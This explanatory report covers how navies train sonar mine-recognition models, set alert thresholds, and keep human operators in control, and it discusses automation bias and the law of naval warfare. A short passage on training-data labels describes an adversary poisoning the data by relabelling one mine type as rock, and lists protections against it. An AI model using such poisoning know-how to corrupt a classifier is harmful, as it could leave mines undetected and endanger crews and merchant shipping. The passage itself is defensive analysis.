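# Training Naval AI Targeting Models and Their Operators, and Involving Operators from Requirements to Revision

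## Naval AI systems and the decisions their operators make

Navies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find mines and submarines, to advise crews on what to engage, and to run uncrewed vessels. A system's operators are the people who use or supervise it in service, including both the sailor at the console and the commander who approves its use.

Mine hunting shows how the work divides between software and people. An underwater drone runs back and forth over the seabed and builds a picture from sonar echoes. Software marks a bright shape with a shadow behind it as a possible mine. A sailor looks at the picture and decides whether to dismiss the shape as a rock or a fish trap, send a camera or a diver for a closer look, keep ships away, or ask for authority to blow it up. The US Navy faced this choice in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, when it used divers and underwater drones to clear Iranian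 mines, as Stephen N R reported in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* (2026).

John Femiani, a computer scientist who works on mine detection, describes the steps in Down To Earth's *How sea mines threaten global trade, and how navies detect them*. Sonar detects contacts, meaning anything unusual on the seabed. Recognition algorithms classify each contact as minelike or benign, and a diver or a camera then identifies it. Until then, a minelike contact is only a possible mine, and crews cannot always confirm it. In MarineLink's *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges*, Commander Herman Lammers, speaking as director of NATO's mine warfare centre, pointed out that crews can classify a mine that lies wholly under the seabed but cannot identify it.

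How much this leaves to the sailor depends on how often the software errs. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, a 2026 US contest for mine-clearing equipment, the organisers set standards for drones that search for mines on the bottom. They preferred at least a 60% chance of classifying a mine correctly and at most a 40% chance of a false alarm, in which the system reports a harmless object as a target. Suppose a patch of seabed holds five mines and 95 harmless objects. A drone that only just met both figures would report three of the mines and, if the 40% applies to each harmless object, 38 of those objects as well. If the 40% is instead the share of reports that are wrong, it would report only two harmless objects, but the first reading fits the notice's wording better. Either way, the drone misses two mines, and the sailor never gets a picture of them to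 judge. The organisers were stricter about drones that destroy bottom mines, which had to reject 95% of harmless objects and get a person's authorisation for each neutralisation. Three companies won prizes that autumn, as Ceder reported in *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (2026). Because the figures are entry standards for a contest, they show what a navy was prepared to consider but don't measure how well its equipment in service performs.

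### What the systems automate and what they leave to people

A target-recognition model is a machine-learning model that does the first check of sensor data, detecting and classifying objects such as mines, ships or aircraft. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that such models had mostly relieved US sailors of sorting fish traps from explosives in drone footage. According to an official at the unit running the project, missions needed ten fewer sailors and ran two days shorter. New Atlas' *US Navy and Lockheed Martin test AI sonar system at RIMPAC 2026* (2026) describes a submarine-hunting system used on helicopters at an exercise off Hawaii. It processed sound from up to eight floating sensors at once and alerted the aircrew to possible threats, and the aircrew sent anything it could not classify to analysts on the ground. In both cases the operator decides whether the system's report is right and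 what to do about it. That division of work is a choice, and the term "automatic target recognition" does not guarantee it. *Advantages of Automatic Target Recognition Multi-Vehicle Synergy in Underwater Environments*, by Liss, Nguyen and Mattern, defines the term as technology that lets underwater vehicles identify targets and also act on them without a human.

Automated air defence long predates modern machine learning. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis, the combat system on many US and allied warships, as automated "from detection to kill". Its radar searches, tracks more than 100 targets and guides missiles at the same time, and the Navy put the first development model on a test ship in 1973. So much is automated because the crew has little time to react. A missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away arrives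 in under a minute and a half. The crew therefore makes most of its decisions beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for the manuals of ship combat systems in general, refers to "doctrine" that people enter by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats, and it distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. The operators choose the rules and the mode. During an engagement, they check how the system has identified what it is tracking, and they can stop it if they notice in time that something is wrong.

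A decision-support system recommends identifications or actions that a person may accept or reject. Navies and joint headquarters use such software for targeting (the US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known example) and for broader planning. ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026) reports that AI products in the US Navy's maritime operations centres already pull together large amounts of data for analysts and generate courses of action for commanders by modelling responses to an enemy's moves. The operator formally makes the whole decision, but the software has already narrowed the options, since a commander who picks one of several proposed courses of action may never learn what the software ranked lower or left out. A 2019 essay from the U.S. Naval Institute proposed countering inflated expectations by calling such tools "partially automated decision support aids" instead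 of intelligent, so that the person on watch remembers that the decision is theirs.

Uncrewed vessels automate steering, navigation and often the search itself. They range from small boats to the 135-foot *Sea Hunter* and *Seahawk*, which carry sensors ahead of crewed ships. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) reports that the US fleet of small surface craft grew from four to several hundred during 2025. Some uncrewed vessels have struck targets in combat. Sailors run the small craft from an operations centre ashore or afloat. Visiting trainees stood watch there and followed the checks that crews make on each boat before and after a run, according to their account, which SURFPAC, the US Pacific surface force, published in 2026. The US Navy has created an enlisted speciality for the work, the robotics specialist, and Air University's *USVDIV 32 Advances Unmanned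 Operations with NATO during BALTOPS 2026* (2026) shows these specialists at a Baltic exercise. Operators decide where a vessel goes, when to take over from its autopilot and, if it carries a weapon, whether it may fire. The categories of naval AI system overlap considerably; for example, an uncrewed boat may tow the sonar that produces images for a target-recognition model.

### Terms for training, control and trust

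A target-recognition model learns from training data, in this case sonar pictures. Each picture has a label recording what somebody thought it showed, such as a mine, a rock or an anchor. The model adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, so it learns the labellers' mistakes too. An operator's decision at the console can also become a label. In Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, the US Navy asked companies for algorithms that keep learning in the field from operators' decisions.

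Descriptions of a person's part in a decision usually refer to a loop. A system with a human in the loop stops and waits for approval, as the prize contest required before a drone destroyed a mine. If the human is on the loop, the system proceeds unless someone intervenes, as a ship's air defence does in automatic mode. Watching a system and stepping in when needed, instead of doing the task by hand, is called supervisory control. The distinction affects how weapons are officially classified. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including weapons that an operator can override.

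Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, warn that the loop is an oversimplified picture, and they set out six dimensions that a NATO research team developed to describe how much control a person has. Applied roughly to the sailor and the sonar picture, these mean that the sailor needs a free choice among the possible actions, some means of changing what the drone does, and time to use it. The sailor also needs to understand the situation around the drone, to understand how the software reached its answer and how good that answer is likely to be, and to be able to predict what the drone will do next. All six are matters of degree. When they are low, the result is what diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have begun to call nominal human control, in which a person sits at the console because a policy requires it but has too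 little time, knowledge or power to change anything.

The prize contest shows how easily this can arise without anyone intending it. Its organisers wanted at most three operator decisions for each object the system tracks, to limit the operator's workload and the traffic on a jammed radio link. Human judgement here means a person's informed decision on whether, when and against what to use force, with a real ability to decide otherwise. Three decisions may be plenty, but whether they amount to human judgement depends on what the operator sees before making them. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify those levels.

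People can also misjudge the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is reliable. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches a system's accuracy in the current conditions. Calibrating trust is difficult mainly because accuracy varies with conditions. A model may do well over sand and badly over rock, so a sailor who trusts it equally over both will rely on it too much over rock or too little over sand. Suppose a model reports 41 mines and 38 of the reports are false alarms. A sailor who dismissed every report without looking would be right 93% of the time but would leave three mines in the water. Doubting this model is reasonable because its advice is poor, but dismissing its reports out of habit after engineers had fixed it would be algorithm aversion.

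A system's lifecycle runs from requirements through design, model training, testing and deployment to revision and retirement. Boardman and McNeish describe it as a continuous cycle. The cycle is long at sea because warships have long service lives, as Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar note in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development* (2026), but an AI model may need changing within weeks.

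### Why recognition does not settle whether to attack

An attack may be unlawful even if the model has identified the object correctly. Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

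A neutral merchant ship, such as a bulk carrier, is a civilian object on an ordinary voyage, and nobody may attack it. Under the San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that lawyers and naval experts completed in 1994, the ship can lose that protection if it lays mines for the enemy or gives information to the enemy's intelligence system. It can also lose protection if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it is carrying contraband or running a blockade, and it then clearly and intentionally refuses to stop after a warning. A model that classifies ships by hull from radar and camera images will correctly return "bulk carrier" with the same confidence whether or not the ship is still protected.

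A model that uses a ship's behaviour as well as its shape must be better to some extent, since software can follow course and speed and flag a ship that keeps going after a warship has hailed it. But the rule requires an actual warning and an intentional refusal, and a ship with a dead radio or a jammed rudder produces the same track as one whose captain is defying the order. Telling them apart may take another call, a helicopter, or a boarding party, precautions that a commander has to order. The commander must still consider proportionality, because there is a civilian crew aboard and perhaps a cargo of oil. A state's legal review of a weapon before it enters service cannot decide these facts in advance.

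The gap between identifying an object and deciding whether it may be attacked is much narrower for mines. A mine has no crew and no civilian use, so identifying an object as an enemy mine nearly settles whether a navy may destroy it. The main remaining question is who or what is near the blast. Enemy warships are an intermediate case, since their status follows from what they are, but a ship that has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. The success of recognition models in mine hunting is therefore weak evidence that they could contribute as much to decisions about attacking ships.

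### Conditions at sea

Water blocks most radio signals, so an underwater drone is often out of contact. Knifefish, a US mine-hunting drone, can use its satellite link only at the surface, and its machine-learning software processes the sonar data after the crew has recovered the vehicle, according to *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV)*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E). Its operator is neither in nor on the loop during the search and looks at the contacts afterwards. On the surface, an enemy can jam the link. If a drone needs approval to destroy a mine, a broken link does little more than delay it, but a ship under missile attack cannot wait. Boardman and McNeish argue that where live supervision fails, prior control may be the only kind available. Commanders limit the area, the hours and the permitted actions in advance, and set conditions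 for aborting. The Naval Institute essay gives the example of a weapon that cannot arm until it has a set number of threat indications, one of them a human classification where practicable. Such rules work better for missiles than for merchant ships, because whoever writes them has to foresee innocent reasons a ship might seem threatening, such as a dead radio or a jammed rudder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, contends that automation bias is strongest where communications fail.

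Data are also scarce. Side-scan sonar images are expensive to collect and label, Femiani notes, and the seabed varies from place to place. An official told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. A difference between training data and the data a model receives in service is called domain shift, and it usually lowers accuracy. Domain shift is one reason for Project AMMO, the US programme for updating mine-recognition models, which Military Times describes in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026). Data on performance in service can be just as scarce. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* covers the ship that carries the Navy's newest mine-hunting equipment. The testing office could not determine whether this equipment was effective because the Navy had supplied too little data on two helicopter-borne components.

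Crews are small, and automation makes them smaller. Using recognition models freed ten sailors from a mine-hunting mission, which left ten fewer people who might have questioned a doubtful picture. Those who remain stand long watches in which very little happens. New Atlas describes sonar specialists who listen for hours for one particular sound, in exercises that are mostly dull. A system that listens for them leaves them with even less to do until it raises an alarm.

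Tankers, ferries and fishing boats use the same straits as warships, and their gear litters the same seabed, so fish traps are a common false alarm in minehunting. A few mines, or even the suspicion of them, can hold up this traffic. In the 1980s, Iran and Iraq laid relatively few mines but forced long, costly clearance operations. When a sailor calls a contact harmless and reopens a lane, the first ship through may well be a merchant ship whose crew cannot check that the lane is safe.

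## How a target-recognition model is trained

Training a mine-recognition model takes six steps. A navy collects sonar images, experts label the objects in them, and engineers split the images into training and test sets. The engineers then fit the model, choose how high its score for an object must be to trigger an alert, and shrink the model to run on an underwater vehicle. Researchers have written a great deal about fitting, but many of the errors that reach an operator start in the images and labels.

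### Collecting the images

Mine hunters mainly use two types of sonar. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to either side of a vehicle and builds up a strip of seabed from the echoes, but the picture gets coarser with distance. Synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes of many pulses along the vehicle's track to act like a much longer receiver, so the picture stays sharp at long range. The vehicle has to hold a slow, straight and very steady course for this to work. *SCTD 3.0* (Zhang, 2026) describes a collection of more than 10,000 synthetic aperture images that has been growing since 2023. A day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable images.

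The images have to cover the conditions the model will meet in service, including the type of seabed. Zhang's surveys included mud, fine sand, gravel and rock, while most older collections came from flat sand or mud. Rough ground matters because rocks and sand ripples return a bright echo and a hard shadow, as mines do, according to *BenthicDINO* (2026), a study of seabed imagery.

The sensor also affects how well a detector works. Zhang trained one detector on images from a 240 kHz sonar and another on images from a 450 kHz sonar. On cones that resonate when sound hits them, as metal ones do, the first scored 0.98 out of 1 and the second 0.67. Zhang attributes the drop partly to the way high-frequency sound fades in water and partly to a shortage of examples, since the 450 kHz images contained only 31 of these cones. The same images contained only two cubes, and the detector scored zero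 on cubes. A navy with only two images of a new type of mine has the same shortage of examples.

Viewing angle can affect whether an object shows up in a sonar image. *Challenges of Labelling Unknown Seabed Munition Dumpsites from Acoustic and Optical Surveys* (Bryan, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) found that some objects were almost invisible when the sonar passed at right angles to its earlier track, and that small objects vanished most often. *Operational Assessment of Side-Scan Sonar Data Applied to Naval Mine Detection* (Caricchio, Mendonca and colleagues, 2025) found that images were best in calm seas, at low speed and at medium range. A model trained only on calm-water images is poorly prepared for a swell, even though calm seas, low speed and medium range are the obvious conditions for collecting training data.

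A collection also needs plenty of harmless objects that look like mines. Gerg and Cowen call these objects confusers in *Exploring the impact of erroneous labels on synthetic aperture sonar classifier performance*. Without confusers, a model can score well by learning to tell mines from empty sand, a task sailors need little help with.

### Labelling what the images show

The surest way to label a contact is to send a diver down to it. That ties up ships and people, so analysts usually label from the sonar picture, sometimes with the help of a photograph. Bryan and colleagues labelled objects this way at a chemical weapons dumpsite in the Skagerrak, off Norway. One person spent 35 hours labelling 5,331 objects in a tenth of a square kilometre. At that pace, the whole 450-square-kilometre survey would take about 157,000 hours, though this is probably an overestimate because the researchers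 had deliberately picked a difficult patch.

They had hoped to check the sonar labels against photographs of the same objects. Many of the objects were missing from the photographs, presumably because sediment covered them, and only 290 photographs were clear enough to use. Checked against those, the labeller's most confident sonar labels were right about 60% of the time with seven classes, such as a 250 kg bomb or a 105 mm shell, and about 80% of the time with four broader classes (bombs, shells, debris and natural objects). Labels more specific than the image supports mostly add errors, and for a first alert the operator mainly needs to know whether the object might be a mine.

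Bryan and colleagues let the labeller rank several possible classes for each object instead of choosing one. The ranking records doubt, but with only one labeller, nobody can tell whether the object itself is ambiguous or only that person is unsure. If two or three experts label the same images independently, their disagreements show which contacts need a camera inspection, a discussion or a permanent "uncertain" label. Labelling seabed types requires similar care. *Addressing Seabed Characterization as Fuzzy Deep Learning Segmentation*, a conference paper focused on Belgium and naval mine-hunting, traces hard-to-explain model errors to labels that draw sharp boundaries on mixed ground.

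Gerg and Cowen tested how wrong labels affect a model, using sonar images that NATO's research vehicle MUSCLE had collected over about a decade. They deliberately switched labels in the training set, in numbers equal to between 10% and 50% of the targets. They trained six types of network ten times at each error level and tested them on correctly labelled images from later years. Labelling targets as background did more damage to the score that reflects how many alerts are real, while labelling background as a target did more damage to the score that weighs detections against false alarms. A team that watches only one of these scores can therefore overlook a serious labelling problem. The results are a best case, because the researchers tuned the models with correct labels.

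Unlike their random errors, an enemy's would be deliberate. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, list corrupted training data and false data from an adversary among the causes of failure in AI for weapons decisions. Someone with access to the labels could mark only one type of mine as rock, which would barely change the model's average score. Sensible protections include a record of who changed each label, tight limits on who may change them, and a separately stored test set with examples of every known type of mine.

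Since experts' time is scarce, engineers can let the model help choose which images the experts label. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) describes a system for radar images of ships in which the software selects the images whose labels should improve it most, a person corrects its answers, and the model trains again. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (De Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar approach for sonar, using labels that an operator supplied during the mission. This can save a lot of labelling. However, if the software picks the images on which its confidence is lowest, it will pass over those it gets wrong with high confidence, so experts should also check a random sample.

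### Synthetic images

Engineers also make artificial images by simulating the echoes from a computer model of a mine on the seabed, training a generative network to imitate real images, or pasting the image of a real mine into an image of a different seabed. Blanford and Williams point out in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers* that a generative network cannot add information that was missing from the images it learned from. A simulator can add new information because its designer can give it a mine that nobody has imaged. However, according to *Beyond Pixel Similarity* (2026), a simulator may get the geometry right and still miss the speckle and stray echoes of real sonar.

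Blanford and Williams measured how much simulated images differ from real ones. In a laboratory, they moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a rail to image plastic spheres on a flat board and, separately, a rough layer of plastic pellets that stood in for the seabed. They simulated the same scenes and trained 14 small networks to tell the real images from the simulated ones. The networks did this perfectly or almost perfectly for the spheres alone. For the pellets alone, most results were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (a network can always tell) to 1 (it cannot tell at all). The task was harder when the images combined a sphere with a rough background.

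Blanford and Williams accept that a model may still learn something useful from images that a network can recognise as fake. In *Mine-JEPA* (2026), Kwon, Choi and colleagues mixed about 256,000 synthetic sonar patches with 153,000 real ones in the first stage of training. The mixture gave their best result at separating mines, other objects and background, but their best reported model for the simpler task of telling mines from non-mines used only real patches. Zhang's review of earlier work found that detectors trained on simulated images alone often do poorly on real ones. Synthetic images therefore seem to be a reasonable supplement to real ones but a poor replacement. *Physics-informed simulation framework for realistic sonar image generation and statistical validation* (2026) notes that few researchers have systematically checked whether synthetic and real sonar images match statistically.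 Engineers therefore have little basis for judging a new batch of synthetic images.

Simulated mines may be better used for testing. Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues (2024), in *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing*, inserted them at random places in the sonar images from a mission and counted how many the recognition software found. By repeating this, they mapped where the software was reliable. Detection was poor in marine growth and better on flat ground. The vehicle can make the map during the mission, taking between half a second and a minute per image, and go back over the areas where detection was poor before it returns.

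### Splitting the data and fitting the model

Engineers divide the labelled images into three sets. They train the model on the training set, tune their choices on the validation set, and use the test set to estimate how well the model will do in service. A random division makes the test too easy, because neighbouring images from one survey show the same seabed and sometimes the same object. Gerg and Cowen trained on roughly the first five years of their images and tested on the last five. The shipwreck test in *BenthicDINO* keeps every survey of a given wreck in the same set. Holding back an entire sea area for testing imitates a deployment best.

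A model contains millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each image it calculates a score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the label. The software then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the loss

Training repeats this for each batch of images. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) is the largest recent study of mine-hunting sonar. In it, the researchers passed the training images through each model 40 times.

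Almost all contacts are harmless, so a model that classified every contact as harmless would have a low average loss. To counter this, Moore and colleagues used focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss on each image by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This reduces the loss to one ten-thousandth for a rock the model identifies correctly with a probability of 0.99, but only to a quarter for a contact where that probability is 0.5.

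A model can overfit, meaning that it fits its training images so closely that it does badly on others. To reduce this risk, engineers can start from a model that has already learned edges and shapes from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Moore and colleagues found that this helped every model they tried. In a smaller comparison, it worked better than starting from radar or ultrasound images, although those look more like sonar. Engineers also alter the training images. Zooming and rotating them raised one model's average precision, a summary of its performance across all thresholds, from 76% to 85%. Rotation helped even though it can make the images physically unrealistic, since sonar shadows always point away from the vehicle.

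When there are very few labelled targets, a model can learn partly from unlabelled images. Kwon and colleagues trained their model on unlabelled patches before showing it any labelled mines. In *Low-Shot Learning for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classification*, Gerg, Lynch and Blanford (2025) took a similar approach for cases with fewer than 100 examples per type of target, using unlabelled images from a laboratory sonar that works in air.

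### Setting the alert threshold

The fitted model gives each contact a score, and somebody has to decide which scores raise an alert. Three ratios describe the result:

- detection rate = mines flagged ÷ all mines
- false-alarm rate = harmless objects flagged ÷ all harmless objects
- precision = mines flagged ÷ all objects flagged

Researchers often call the detection rate "recall" and combine it with precision into one number, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. What happens to precision depends heavily on how rare mines are. If b is the share of contacts that are mines, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

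precision = D × b ÷ (D × b + F × (1 − b))

This example compares two thresholds on a hypothetical survey of 10,000 contacts, 20 of which are mines. The number of mines flagged is an average over many such surveys.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mines flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 95% | 2% | 19 | about 200 | about 9% |
| Lower | 99% | 10% | 19.8 | about 1,000 | about 2% |

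At the higher threshold, a false-alarm rate of 2% across 9,980 harmless objects produces about 200 false alarms. The operator has about 219 alerts to check, roughly one in 12 of them a mine, and the model misses one mine. At two minutes each, the checks take a little over seven hours. At the lower threshold they take 34 hours, and the model detects less than one more mine on average.

Even that gain depends on the operator staying alert. With the lower threshold, about 50 of every 51 alerts are false, and an operator who has dismissed 50 rocks in a row may well give the next picture less attention. If the operator becomes 4% less likely to recognise a flagged mine, the gain disappears, because 96% of 19.8 is about 19. With a threshold high enough to keep the alerts believable, the operator may instead come to treat everything the model left unflagged as safe. The right threshold depends on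 how many people are available, how much time they have, and whether a second search will follow.

Published accuracy figures often don't show this effect because researchers test on data with a much higher proportion of targets than a real search would have. *Sea-Scan* (2026) describes a model that detects ships by the sound reaching a seabed cable, including ships that do not broadcast their position. The test used 454 ship crossings and 454 stretches of noise. The model detected 444 of the ships and raised nine false alarms, so 98% of its alerts were real. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only 20 ships in 10,000 events, only 9% of its alerts would be real, about the same as for the higher threshold in the mine example.

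Operators would find it easier to judge an alert if the score were a true probability. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes a well-calibrated classifier as one whose probabilities match, on average, how often each class occurs. Among contacts with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be mines:

probability of a mine, given a score of s = s

Many models lack this kind of calibration, which is separate from the operator's calibrated trust. Moore and colleagues note that focal loss, which helps with rare targets, tends to produce badly calibrated scores. Caricchio and colleagues recommend an alert threshold of 0.70 for their mine detector, while Zhang's 240 kHz detector had its best F1 score at a threshold of 0.182. A sailor who moved from one system to the other and read both scores as the percentage chance that a detection was correct would be badly misled.

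Scores also become miscalibrated when the share of mines changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set in which half the contacts are mines, so nine mines get that score for every harmless object that does. In the invented survey, harmless objects outnumber mines by 499 to one. If both mines and harmless objects look as they did in the test set, one mine will score 0.9 for every 55 harmless objects that do, so a contact with that score has about a 2% chance of being a mine. Engineers can correct for this if they know roughly how many mines to expect, but in a real minefield the navy is usually still trying to find that out.

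### Accuracy in a new place

Moore and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how well models perform at a new site. They used 500,000 sonar patches from three sea areas with different seabeds and water conditions. They trained each model on two areas and tested it on the third, rotating the areas so that each served as the test site. They compared 14 large networks with two small ones from earlier sonar research, which had been kept small to avoid overfitting. The best large network, with 87 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with about 0.70 for the small ones.

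Size alone did not explain the gain. One design did no better with 303 million parameters than with 22 million, and another was almost useless until the researchers initialized it with weights pretrained on ImageNet. But larger models rarely did worse, which is evidence against the old advice to keep sonar models small.

The 0.92 is probably somewhat higher than a navy would get in new waters. Moore and colleagues chose their training settings by the average score across the same three areas they report on, and afterward set the alert threshold to give the best F1, neither of which a navy could do on entering new waters. Moore and colleagues also removed or duplicated harmless patches until about seven in every 37 patches showed a target. With that mix, if precision and detection rate were both 0.92, the false-alarm rate was about 1.9%. In the invented survey, such a model would flag 18 mines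 and 186 harmless objects, so again only 9% of its alerts would be mines.

Other recent studies report high scores from easier tests. Caricchio and colleagues collected real side-scan images in a test area laid out like a port, and their detector reached a precision of 0.93 and a detection rate of 0.83. These results support its use in similar harbours. Kwon and colleagues used 1,170 images containing 668 labelled objects, and their model reached an F1 of 0.935 in distinguishing mines from non-mines. A general vision model trained on 1.7 billion images scored 0.922. Their model found about 91% of the mines and the general model 88%, but the test set probably held only about 44 mines, so the difference is only one or two mines. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, and their model had already processed them without labels.

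These percentages don't cover the whole search if another program picks out the contacts first. Moore and colleagues used a detector that looks for strong echoes, and any mine it misses never reaches the recognition model or the operator. If the detector passes on 90% of mines and the model recognises 95% of those, the system finds about 86%. Detectors can miss far more at sea. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) reports on NATO trials off Portugal in which the existing detector found 28% of the targets and a newer network that searched the full image found 56%.

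### Unfamiliar seabeds and confident errors

Training lowers the average error on the training images but doesn't guarantee accuracy on other images, because a model may learn accidental patterns. If the navy laid its practice mines mostly on smooth sand, the model may treat smooth sand as evidence of a mine and then make more errors on gravel. Much of the error from domain shift arises this way. Guerneve and colleagues, who work for a company that supplies mine-hunting software, found that recognition degrades rapidly on complex seabeds, through both false alarms and missed objects. Navy SBIR describes the same problem in the US Navy's own software, which was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and performs poorly in coastal waters with plenty of it.

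*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, reports that radar images change markedly with the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle. A model that recognises ships in radar images therefore needs testing on a radar and at angles that were absent from its training, much as a mine model needs testing in a new sea area.

An unfamiliar object causes a different kind of error. A model with only two possible answers, mine and harmless, has to divide its probability between them and cannot label an object as unfamiliar. If the enemy lays a mine with a new irregular shape, and its outline shares a few features with the boulders in the training set, the model may call it harmless with a score of 0.99. That score measures how clearly the features fall on one side of the boundary the model has learned, and they can do so even when the object resembles nothing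 in the training data. Engineers have developed methods to estimate a model's uncertainty separately, but *Calibrated and uncertain?* cites evidence that several of them can also report very low uncertainty for unfamiliar data. In new waters, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a classification is correct, and an operator cannot tell from the score that the waters are new to the model.

Some partial remedies give the operator information besides the score. In the Portuguese trials, one network also rated the quality of each sonar image. Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20% but also slightly lowered the chance of classifying a mine correctly. The simulated mines inserted by Guerneve and colleagues show where the model is weak on the seabed at hand, but only for the types of mine that the engineers thought to simulate.

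The US Navy's mine-hunting programme has considered keeping many models instead of one. Its manager, Captain Jon Haase, described a "fleet of models" with a register of which to use in each environment, in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*. The approach depends on someone knowing the vehicle's environment and on a suitable model existing. If none exists, the navy has to retrain a model. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that Project AMMO cut retraining time from six months to a few days.

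### Compressing the model for the vehicle

An underwater vehicle out of contact must run the model on its own computer, which has limited power and memory. To make the model fit, engineers can store each parameter with fewer digits, delete parameters that contribute little, or train a small model to copy the answers of a large one. Moore and colleagues' best model would take up about 350 megabytes at four bytes per parameter and 87 megabytes at one byte.

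Processing power is often a tighter limit than storage, because the same computer has to turn raw echoes into images while the model runs. The full-image search in the Portuguese trials combined eight networks, which MUSCLE's processor could not run alongside its other tasks. The team achieved the 56% detection rate by running them afterwards on recorded data, and MUSCLE could not have matched it during the mission.

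Results from Kwon and colleagues suggest that small models may be good enough. Their version with 5.5 million parameters matched the F1 of one four times its size, but they tested both on familiar data. Moore and colleagues found the benefit of larger models in unfamiliar sea areas. Compression might therefore reduce performance only slightly on familiar images but more in a strait that the navy has never surveyed. In a US Navy presentation on Project AMMO, Chen calls for shrinking models without sacrificing performance, then validating them and recording their lineage, meaning which data and earlier versions each came from. Engineers need to validate the compressed model itself, at sites they held back from training, and set the alert threshold again, because compression can shift the scores.

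## How people over-trust and under-trust automated advice

Even a well-tested model makes errors, and navies count on operators to catch them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two ways operators can fail to do this when they rely too much on the system. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert.

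A sailor who looks at a picture of a mine and agrees with the model's label of "rock" makes an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the sailor checks the whole sonar strip but passes over a half-buried mine because the software drew no box around it. If the sailor never receives the picture, the miss is due only to the model.

Operators find out about false alarms much sooner than about misses. If a diver checks a reported mine and finds an oil drum, the false alarm is known that day, but a missed mine may stay unknown until a second survey finds it or a ship hits it. An operator may therefore come to doubt the system's alerts but still trust it too much when it raises none.

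Algorithm aversion can begin when people watch a system fail. They tend to distrust it afterwards, even if it is normally very reliable, according to research that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) review in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People who are confident in their own ability also take less advice. Both too little trust and too much can be deadly. The crew of USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from Aegis before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and US Army Patriot crews accepted wrong identifications and shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

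### Why reliable systems are hard to monitor

The more reliable a system is, the less an operator gains by checking it. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If the system is wrong one time in ten, the operator finds an error every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, finding an error takes about 33 hours. For almost all of that time, an operator who checks gets the same results as one who accepts everything.

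People's attention can drift without their intending it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried the company's driver-assistance system in 2016. He praised it and admitted he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Experiments show the same tendency. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

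Relying more on a better system is still reasonable up to a point. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of its answers are uncaught errors. Engineers improve the system until it is wrong only 1% of the time, and the operator gets bored and catches only 20% of the errors. Uncaught errors fall to 0.8% of answers, so the crew is safer although the operator contributes less. Then the ship moves to a seabed where the system is wrong 10% of the time again. If the operator still catches only 20% of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 8% of answers, four times the rate with the original system.

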